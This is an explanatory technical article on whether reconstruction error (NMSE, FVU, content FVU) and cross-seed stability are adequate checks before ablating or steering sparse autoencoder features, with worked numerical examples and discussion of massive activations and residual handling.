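# Reconstruction error and cross-seed stability as checks before causal analysis of sparse autoencoder features

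## What sparse autoencoder features are and what a causal claim about them says

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to break that activity into parts small enough to interpret. They then delete or amplify a feature, run the rest of the network, and see how the output changes. If a chatbot stops refusing requests when a feature labelled "refusal" is deleted, that feature may appear to have caused the refusals.

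Researchers often propose two checks as conditions for causal analysis of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. The SAE must reproduce the larger network's activity with little error, and the feature must reappear when someone retrains the SAE from a different random starting point. The value of these checks depends on what an SAE computes and on the exact content of the causal claim.

### Superposition

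A model activation is the vector (a list of numbers) that a network holds at one layer for one token of text or one patch of an image. Trying to interpret this vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that activate in several unrelated contexts, a problem known as polysemanticity. One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron.

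This is possible because a space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. These directions interfere with each other, so activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network will use such directions despite the interference when the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. They trained a toy network to compress five input properties of varying importance into two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this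 carries over to real networks.

If real networks do something similar, they represent concepts as directions, and an SAE is a method for finding those directions. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) later trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

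### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a list of codes f, and the decoder turns the codes back into an approximate activation x̂:

f(x) = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

E has one row for each of the m features, and m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column dᵢ of D is a decoder direction, and together these columns form the dictionary. Each feature therefore has an encoder row, which determines when it fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the sum when it fires. The equations don't require the two to point the same way. The residual, r = x − x̂, is the part of x that the sum misses.

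Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the residual. S(f) penalizes using many features, and λ controls how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some recipes add a term to revive features that have stopped firing. Neither term shown here involves the larger network's output or any human concept.

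A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take the activation x = (3, 2) and three features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), each of length one. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so d₃ has to lean against the other two. Let each encoder row equal its decoder direction, let every entry of b be −0.5, let c be zero, and let σ be ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then:

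- Feature 1 reads 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
- Feature 2 reads 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
- Feature 3 reads −1.8 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −3.9, which ReLU turns into 0.

The codes are (2.5, 1.5, 0), the reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5) and the residual is (0.5, 0.5). The residual's squared length is 0.5, compared with 13 for the activation. Two features fired on this input. The average number of features that fire per input, taken over many inputs, is called L0.

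SAEs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The early recipe combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes S(f) the sum of the codes. This provides a usable gradient for training, but it penalizes a code's size as well as its presence, so the codes come out too small. The bias of −0.5 in the example has a similar effect, because it removes faint readings but also subtracts 0.5 from every feature that should fire. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the shrinkage in a toy model by holding fixed which features fired and letting their codes readjust. The codes of the L1-trained SAE shifted by 22.5%, while those of a TopK SAE hardly changed. Training can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or which features fire, by shrinking every code and lengthening every decoder direction to match. The usual fix is to hold decoder directions at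 length one.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest readings for each input. With k = 1 and no bias, the example gives codes of (3, 0, 0) and a residual of (0, 2). L0 is always k, which makes SAEs easy to compare, but every input gets k active features whether or not it needs that many. Features that are never among the k largest also stop learning. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, and they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

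BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch instead of to each input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the B × k largest readings across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. In one of their SAEs, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. Because an input's codes would otherwise depend on the other inputs in its batch, they switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it by taking the smallest code kept in each of a number of batches and averaging these values. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

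In JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), each feature has its own learned threshold θᵢ. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. With thresholds of 0.5 and no bias, the example yields codes of (3, 2, 0) and no residual, because the threshold removes faint readings without shrinking strong ones. The loss penalises L0 directly. A hard jump gives no gradient for learning the threshold, so training uses a smoothed estimate. The drawback is that researchers can't set L0 in advance and have to try several values of λ to see what L0 each one produces.

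### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation. Steering adds the feature's direction to it, scaled by a chosen strength α:

ablation: x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

steering: x′ = x + α dᵢ

In both cases the researcher replaces x with x′ and runs the remaining layers. With the ReLU codes of the example, ablating feature 2 turns (3, 2) into (3, 0.5). The remaining 0.5 is part of the residual, which the formula does not change. When features outnumber dimensions, steering along one can also change the codes of others. In the example, steering along feature 3 with α = 1 gives (2.4, 1.2). Encoding this new activation shows that the codes of features 1 and 2 have fallen to 1.9 and 0.7, while feature 3 still does not fire.

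Some studies, including *Steering LLMs?* (2026), steer by clamping, which sets the code fᵢ(x) to a chosen value α for every input. If the residual is left in place, clamping changes x to x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ, so clamping to zero is the same as ablation.

Ablation and steering test different things, and their results can disagree. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the feature, while steering tests whether the feature's direction can produce the behaviour. Ablation has no effect on inputs where the code is already zero, but steering works whether or not the feature was firing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering because SAEs often split one representation across several features. If one of them is removed, the others can still produce the behaviour, so ablation understates the removed feature's role. The paper acknowledges that steering pushes the model into activations unlike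 those it normally produces.

### Three claims that look alike

Suppose a feature is labeled "refusal", and ablating it makes a model refuse less often. People draw at least three different conclusions from this result.

The most modest causal claim is an *edit claim*, for example that subtracting a particular vector on a particular set of prompts lowers the refusal rate by a measured amount. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through the refusal case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* and accept only the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. An edit claim requires little from the SAE beyond a direction and a code. A vector from another method would work as well if the experiment compared it with suitable controls.

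A *concept claim* is the stronger claim that the concept named by the label, refusal, drives the behaviour. For this to be true, the feature must fire when, and only when, the concept is present, and the edit must work through that concept rather than through something else mixed into the same direction. Labels usually come from the texts that make a feature fire most strongly, which are evidence about when it fires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that a feature's effects can be far from what those texts suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with features that fired most strongly on an AI's disclaimers about itself. The Qwen model switched to a contemplative voice, and the Gemma model began to speak as a collective "we". Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a steering vector that reliably controls a behaviour may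 still entangle several concepts.

The strongest causal claim is a *mechanism claim*, which comes in two forms. One is that the model computes its refusals through this unit. To support it, a researcher has to show that the edit acted on the pathway the model normally uses. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which an intervention changed the output through a parallel pathway that was inactive until the edit activated it. The unit must also be part of the model's own computation, not just part of the SAE's description of it. Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sparse decompositions can score about equally well on the SAE's training loss, so a good score does not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

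The other form is that a set of features, taken together, accounts for the behaviour. This is a claim about coverage, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, offer a way to measure it. They treat features and residuals as nodes in the model's computation, pick a set C of nodes, fix everything outside C at its average value, and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

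where m is a measure of performance on the task, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged out. A score of 1 means that C does everything the model does, and 0 means that it adds nothing. They also score the nodes left *out* of C, because a high score there would mean that C had missed part of the mechanism. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, where half of it took around 1,500 neurons. (The comparison flatters the features somewhat, since a residual is a whole vector and counts as one node.) For one of the tasks they also cut a circuit down to 86 nodes so that a person could annotate it, and that one scored 0.21.

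Published papers do not always keep these claims separate. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the reported method establishes. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to the findings themselves, since a verb like "encodes" can mean a correlation to one reader and a cause to another.

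### The two gates

A gate is a pass-or-fail threshold that an SAE or a feature must meet before causal analysis begins. Put together, the two checks make this rule: ablate or steer a feature, and draw causal conclusions from the result, only if

1. the SAE's normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is below a set value, and
2. the feature has a match in a second SAE, trained identically except for the random seed, and the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions is above a set value.

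Normalized mean squared error (NMSE) is the mean squared residual divided by the mean squared size of the activations, and it is about 0.04 in the worked example. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The argument for checking reconstruction error before causal analysis is that an ablation deletes one term from a sum that is supposed to equal the activation. If the sum leaves out much of the activation, whatever drives the behaviour may be in the missing part, which no feature represents. Gao and colleagues look at the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error because an SAE with any error may have missed the features that matter most for behaviour. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. At least one intervention study cites its reconstruction score as a condition for its results to be valid.

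The stability gate is meant to catch features that depend on the random seed. The SAE loss has many local optima, and the seed helps determine which one a training run reaches. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the seed more than the model, and another laboratory that retrained the SAE would not have the feature it needed to repeat the experiment.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, give the fullest argument for consistency, which they call a prerequisite for the scientific validity and practical utility of SAE features. In its strong form, consistency means that two training runs produce the same dictionary up to reordering and rescaling, so that every direction aᵢ in one has a partner a′ⱼ in the other with aᵢ = λᵢa′ⱼ for some non-zero number λᵢ. They argue that researchers who label thousands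 of features would rather not start again after every run. They also argue that causal methods such as steering and ablation presuppose a well-defined, repeatable target, usually without anyone checking that there is one. They accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, and ask for consistency only when claims, including causal ones, are meant to be scientifically robust. Xiangchen Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, uses the argument to propose an order of work in which researchers find stable variables first, then the causal structure among them, and intervene last. He describes consistency as necessary but "not a full causal guarantee".

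Song and colleagues ask researchers to measure and report an average over the whole dictionary, but they name no cosine similarity below which a single feature should be excluded from causal analysis, so none of this is quite the gate stated above.

From the same instability, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and should not be taken as a complete and universal list of what the model uses. They use a threshold to count shared features. A feature counts as shared between two SAEs if it has the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. On their view, there are many useful ways to decompose the space, and each training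 run produces one of them.

The disagreement is partly about what features are for. If a feature is meant to be a unit of the model's own computation, one that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained is a poor candidate. Its disappearance matters less if the feature is only a tool for describing or changing the model's behaviour. Song and colleagues reply to this pragmatic view that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable to science when its parts are demonstrably stable.

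## Measuring reconstruction error

The reconstruction gate compares an SAE's reconstruction error with a threshold. Researchers compute this error in several ways, and two reasonable versions can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same SAE. All of them start from the mean squared error (MSE), which has no fixed scale. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that MSE varies substantially across layers and model sizes, partly because activations tend to have larger norms in later layers. Researchers therefore divide the MSE by some measure of activation size.

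### Four scores and how they convert

NMSE = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

reconstruction cosine = E[ x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖) ]

E is the average over the evaluated activations, x̄ is their mean, and FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained. NMSE compares the SAE with a reconstruction that is always zero, while FVU uses the mean activation as the baseline. An SAE with an FVU of 1 does no better than guessing the mean, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that a bad enough SAE can score above 1.

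To convert between NMSE and FVU, split the squared size of the activations into the part that belongs to their mean and the variance around it:

E‖x‖² = ‖x̄‖² + E‖x − x̄‖²

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, uses this identity to compute the variance. If the mean holds a share q of the squared size, then FVU = NMSE / (1 − q), so an NMSE is hard to judge without knowing q. With q = 0.8, an NMSE of 0.05 is an FVU of 0.25. With q = 0.96, an SAE that returned the mean for every input would have an NMSE of 0.04 and pass a threshold of 0.05.

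The reconstruction cosine measures whether x̂ points the same way as x, and it ignores length. Suppose that for some activation the residual is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the reconstruction. Then x is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are x̂ and the residual. The cosine is ‖x̂‖/‖x‖, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² = 1 − cos²

The TopK codes in the earlier example fit this case. The activation was (3, 2), the reconstruction (3, 0) and the residual (0, 2), so the squared cosine is 9/13 and the normalised error is 4/13. Reporting both numbers adds little here, because the cosine adds information only when the reconstruction has the wrong length. The ReLU codes gave (2.5, 1.5), which has a cosine of 0.999 with the activation. The formula gives an error of about 0.002, but the true error is 0.038 because the codes were too small. Over a whole dataset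 the formula matches the error less closely, since the cosine is usually a plain mean over tokens and NMSE gives long activations more weight. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports MSE, explained variance and cosine side by side, and calls such metrics insufficient for evaluating an SAE.

A metric's name does not reliably indicate its formula. Gao and colleagues report a "normalized" MSE, but they divide by the error of always predicting the mean, so their number is an FVU. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compute explained variance from the variance of the residual instead of its mean squared length. A constant offset does not change the variance, so an SAE whose output was wrong by the same vector on every token would still score a perfect 1. Training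 normally removes such an offset through the decoder's bias, but a researcher who subtracts the mean activation before encoding and forgets to add it back would introduce one, and the score would not change.

### Choices that move the score

NMSE and FVU, as defined above, are pooled, meaning they add up the error over all tokens and divide once. The alternative is to compute a ratio for each token and average the ratios. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pools over held-out tokens, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) averages over data points and also calls the result FVU.

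The pooled NMSE and the average of the per-token ratios can differ greatly. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens each have a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 25, and the last has a squared length of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 100. The pooled NMSE is 2,575 / 1,009,900, or about 0.0025, while the average of the per-token ratios is about 0.25. Both are correct, but only the average shows that the squared error is a quarter of the squared length for nearly every token. Percentiles of the per-token ratios would also show this.

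Real language models contain outliers of this kind, often at the first position in a text. Gao and colleagues found that first-token activations in GPT-2 small are more than ten times as long as the others at most layers, and that SAEs reconstruct them with unusually low normalised error. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text because some SAEs were never trained on them. Excluding these tokens doesn't remove the outlier in GPT-2, because its tokenizer adds no beginning marker by default and the outlier falls on an ordinary first word.

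FVU also depends on text length, because each text has one first token and shorter texts therefore have a larger share of them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) evaluated a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M and measured an FVU of 0.024 on 128-token chunks and 0.119 on contexts of 2,049 tokens. A gate at 0.05 would accept this SAE only with the shorter chunks.

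Rescaling the activations also changes the weighting. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before they encode it or measure its error, so no token can dominate the total. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single SAE for several blocks of an image-generating model, also computes FVU on normalised activations. Scores from either paper cannot be compared with scores computed on raw activations.

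Any reconstruction score also depends on how many features the SAE can use. Delisle and Tan lowered the FVU of their GPT-2 SAEs from 0.0083 to 0.0051 by raising L0, the number of active features per token, from 32 to 128. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal no structure. Reports of reconstruction error should therefore include L0 and the dictionary size.

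The evaluation text also matters. *SAEBench* uses web pages, and Delisle and Tan use Wikipedia articles. A researcher who studies refusals could not learn from either how well the SAE reconstructs activations on the prompts that produce refusals. The simplest solution is to recompute the error on the prompts used in the causal experiment.

Random noise is a smaller problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared each *SAEBench* metric's variation between SAE designs with its fluctuation between checkpoints of a single training run. The ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and explained variance, the highest of all the metrics. These scores are therefore precise, but they can still leave out most of the error that matters to researchers.

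### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers of a language model produce them, and the tokens that carry them act as attention sinks, which attention heads in later layers attend to by default. Massive activations increase the variance of the activations along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most, accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

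FVU's subtraction of the mean doesn't correct for this, because so few tokens are affected. Suppose that 1% of tokens have the value 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The mean is 10, and its square accounts for only 100 of the average squared value of 10,000. The other 99% is variance, which FVU counts in full.

The effect on the score follows from splitting the residual in two. Let w₁ be the share of variance along the first principal component. Each residual has a part along this component and a part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up. Therefore

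FVU = w₁ · FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

where FVU₁ is the same ratio computed along the component alone, and FVU_content is the ratio computed on everything else. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the component "content variance". Training minimises squared error, so an SAE learns to reconstruct the largest component almost perfectly. In their SAEs, error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

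FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

The multiplier 1/(1 − w₁) is the dominance factor. For their own SAEs on nine models, the measured ratio was within 0.2% of this approximation.

In GPT-2, w₁ is 0.9685 and the FVU is 0.0044. The dominance factor is about 32, which makes the content FVU 0.14. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance is missing 14% of everything outside one direction. Qwen-2.5-7B is more extreme. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, but w₁ is 0.99888, so the dominance factor is about 890 and the content FVU is 0.33. (When w₁ is this close to 1, rounding it is dangerous. Using 0.999 would give a factor of 1,000.)

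By the same equation, an SAE that reconstructed the first principal component perfectly and returned the mean for everything else would have an FVU of 1 − w₁, which is about 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.001 for Qwen. An SAE could therefore pass a gate by reconstructing a single direction. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets an explained variance close to 1 as a sign that the SAE retains nearly all the information in the original vectors, but this is safe only if no single direction dominates the variance.

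For a causal claim about a concept such as refusal, content FVU is more relevant than ordinary FVU, which gives a lot of weight to a high-variance component that seems to hold little information about what the text says. The component does matter for prediction. When Delisle and Tan fixed it at its average value, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. But setting it to its average for each token *position* brought GPT-2's loss back to 3.93, so GPT-2 uses almost nothing from it beyond the position. Qwen's loss only came down to 4.44. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers on four text-classification tasks. On GPT-2, the classifiers' average accuracy was 80% with the full activation, 80% with the component removed and 38% with the component alone.

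Reconstructing from 64 further principal components, the same number as the SAE's active features, gave a content FVU of 0.54 in GPT-2 and 0.59 in Qwen. An SAE content FVU of 0.14 or 0.33 is therefore not evidence that the SAE is unusually bad.

### Training without the dominant component

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the training activations and find their first principal component.
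2. Remove that component from every activation and train the SAE on what is left.
3. When using the SAE, add the removed component and the mean back to its output.

The rest of the model still receives the component, so the model's attention sinks keep working, but the SAE no longer has to represent it. The table gives results for six of the tested models. Splice cost is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

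| Model | w₁ | FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
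| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The headline gains, a 34% lower content FVU and a 44% lower splice cost, come from Qwen. Across the other eight models with full results, content FVU fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and splice cost by 0.6% to 10.6%. Bypass also gets one extra number per token, the size of the removed component. When Delisle and Tan removed one active feature to compensate for this extra number, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU, and the three other models they tested kept between 68% and 80%.

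The improvement probably comes from freeing features that the SAE would otherwise use for the dominant component. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions partly aligned with that component. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen, which may be why Qwen gained so much more. Despite the better reconstruction, average accuracy at classifying text from a small number of features changed by less than one percentage point. Bypass made a much larger difference to whether the features with the largest ablation effects recur across seeds.

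Whitening is another option. It rescales the activations before they enter the SAE so that their principal components have more equal variance. On Qwen it cut content FVU by 39%, slightly more than bypass did in the same comparison, but raised ordinary FVU to 2.4 times its original value. A gate based on ordinary FVU would therefore favor the SAE trained without whitening, even though it reconstructs content less accurately.

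If an SAE is already trained, only the scoring method needs to change. Computing w₁ and content FVU requires the activations and their first principal component, but no retraining. For the released Pythia-160M SAE, FVU rose from 0.024 on short texts to 0.119 on long ones, while content FVU fell from 0.194 to 0.178.

### Which released SAEs are affected

Delisle and Tan scored several public collections of SAEs this way. The median ratio of content FVU to ordinary FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 1.49 for the Pythia SAEs. It was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their published scores need little correction. Some layers are exceptions, such as layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ratio for Gemma Scope was 1.56.

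Preprocessing explains some of these differences. The OpenAI SAEs come from Gao and colleagues, who normalise each activation. The ratio for a GPT-2 SAE was 1.03 on normalised activations, but 10.9 when Delisle and Tan scored the same SAE on the original activations.

Qwen Scope had a median ratio of 98.8, but the simple formula does not hold for it. Its developers left activations of extreme length out of training, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. On all tokens, one layer-7 SAE had an FVU of 1.02 and a content FVU of 178, a ratio of 175. With w₁ at 99.71%, the formula gives a ratio of about 345. The actual ratio was lower because the SAE also reconstructed the dominant component poorly. Without the longest 0.8% of activations, its FVU was 0.240 and its content FVU was 0.247. The SAE works on ordinary tokens, so a researcher who uses it should leave the extreme ones out of both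 the evaluation and the experiment.

The problem also varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. An FVU threshold chosen at one layer therefore means something different at another.

Vision models have massive activations too. In DINOv2-base, which represents images as patches, the component held 96% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's SAEs had an FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. Some vision models have extra "register" tokens that hold the large values in place of the image patches. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, the component held only 4% of the variance. The ordinary FVU was 0.43, more than thirty times as high as without registers, while the content FVU was 0.44, only about 1.3 times as high.

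### Splice cost

All the scores so far measure distance in activation space. Splice cost measures what the error does to the model's predictions. The researcher runs the model on some text, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the average prediction loss with that of the untouched model:

splice cost = loss(x̂) − loss(x)

The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Splicing in the reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss by 0.081, which means the model gave the correct tokens about 8% less probability, as a geometric average. Some studies also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full set of predicted probabilities before and after the splice. This catches changes that cancel out in the average loss.

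Papers often convert splice cost to a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines "loss recovered" as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss(x̂) − loss(x)) / (loss(0) − loss(x))

where loss(0) is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still uses this baseline. The problem is that zeroing the activation at a whole layer is so destructive that almost anything looks good in comparison. If it raised the loss by 6, a splice cost of 0.08 would count as 98.7% recovered, and a splice cost ten times as large would still count as 87%. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They preferred to ask how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and the answer was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

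Splice cost and reconstruction error often move together, but not reliably enough for one to replace the other. At a fixed L0, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between MSE and splice cost as they made the SAE larger. Across the layers of GPT-2 there was no clear relation, and first tokens had low normalised error but a larger effect on the loss than other positions. The two measures also disagree across the models in the table, where Gemma-2-9B has about five times the FVU of Pythia-6.9B but a third of its splice cost. Content FVU ranks those two models correctly, but Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU in the table and the second-highest splice cost.

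The increase in loss when the reconstruction is spliced into the model is useful for a causal study because it measures an effect on behaviour. However, it is an average over tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with refusals. A researcher studying refusals can instead measure the refusal rate and check that it holds up when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Even when the loss increases only slightly, the reconstruction error can still have structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that part of the error is linearly predictable from the activation itself.

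### Where the cut-offs come from

No published work appears to justify any particular cut-off. Papers describe scores as good or acceptable, but nobody seems to have shown that causal conclusions become reliable below a given NMSE or FVU. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write that an explained variance of 0.67 "would typically be interpreted as reasonably strong reconstruction", which describes a convention. *SharedSAE* presents an FVU of 0.400 as an improvement on the 0.492 of earlier SAEs with the same dictionary size.

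A single FVU threshold seems unlikely to work for all these cases. Delisle and Tan list 44 released SAEs besides the Pythia and Qwen Scope ones, with FVUs from 0.0504 to 0.42. A threshold of 0.05 would reject all 44, including many whose content FVU is well below 0.33, but accept the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs that miss a third of the content variance. Applying the threshold to content FVU instead would remove this distortion, but its value would still be arbitrary until someone measured how causal results change as the error rises.

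## How the unreconstructed part of an activation affects causal results

An SAE's residual can distort a causal experiment in two ways. It may cause some of the behaviour that the researcher wants to trace to features, and some methods of ablating a feature delete the residual too. NMSE and FVU measure only the residual's size, but the distortion also depends on its direction.

### Size and direction

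Let m(x) be a number that summarises the behaviour, such as the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. Let g be the gradient of m at x, the vector of rates at which m changes along each coordinate of the activation. Replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ = x − r then changes m by

m(x̂) − m(x) ≈ −g·r = −‖g‖ ‖r‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and r. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats m as a straight slope around x and ignores curvature. Reconstruction error depends on ‖r‖ but contains no information about ‖g‖ or θ.

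A small residual limits the change in the output, which to first order can't exceed ‖g‖‖r‖, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and r is the residual. This bound is loose. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018, so a residual pointing in a random direction would typically cause less than 2% of the maximum change.

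Here is an example in two dimensions. Take x = (10, 5), m(x) = 2 and g = (0.1, 5), so the behaviour is fifty times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first. Two SAEs leave different residuals:

| | Residual | NMSE | Change in m | m after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (3, 0) | 0.072 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| SAE B | (0, 0.5) | 0.002 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

A gate at 0.05 rejects A and accepts B. But if a positive m means that the model refuses, only B reverses the model's decision.

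In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. At the same number of active features per token (L0), these SAEs caused less than 45% of the increase in prediction loss that ordinary SAEs did. One of them matched an ordinary SAE's loss increase of about 0.145 with an L0 of 27.5 instead of 69.4. However, it reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in later layers, which brought most of those errors close to the ordinary SAE's and kept most of the improvement in loss. A small increase in loss when an SAE's output replaces the original activations is thus not enough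 to support a claim about mechanism, because the replacement may change how the model computes its predictions.

### Ablation with and without the residual

Ablation as defined earlier leaves the residual in place. Another common method encodes the activation, sets one code to zero and decodes the result, which loses the residual:

residual kept: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

residual lost: x″ = x̂ − fᵢdᵢ = x − r − fᵢdᵢ

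The two edited activations differ by exactly r. Suppose SAE B has a feature whose contribution to x is (4, 0.1). Subtracting it lowers m by 0.1 × 4 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.9, which gives four possible readings of m:

| | Feature present | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Residual kept | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Residual lost | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The feature's effect is −0.9 in both rows. However, a researcher who decodes the edited code and compares the result with the untouched model would see a change from 2.0 to −1.4 and attribute an effect of −3.4 to the feature. The change of sign would also seem to come from the feature, although losing the residual was enough to cause it. The correct baseline for a decoded edit is the unedited reconstruction.

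The rows agree because m is linear in this example. The later layers of a real network are nonlinear, so a feature can have a different effect on the true activation than on the reconstruction. Measuring all four cells shows how large the difference is.

Keeping the residual supports claims about how an edit affects the real model at any NMSE, because only the subtracted vector changes. A null result is harder to interpret. If ablating a "refusal" feature changes nothing, the residual may contain enough of the same concept for the model to keep refusing.

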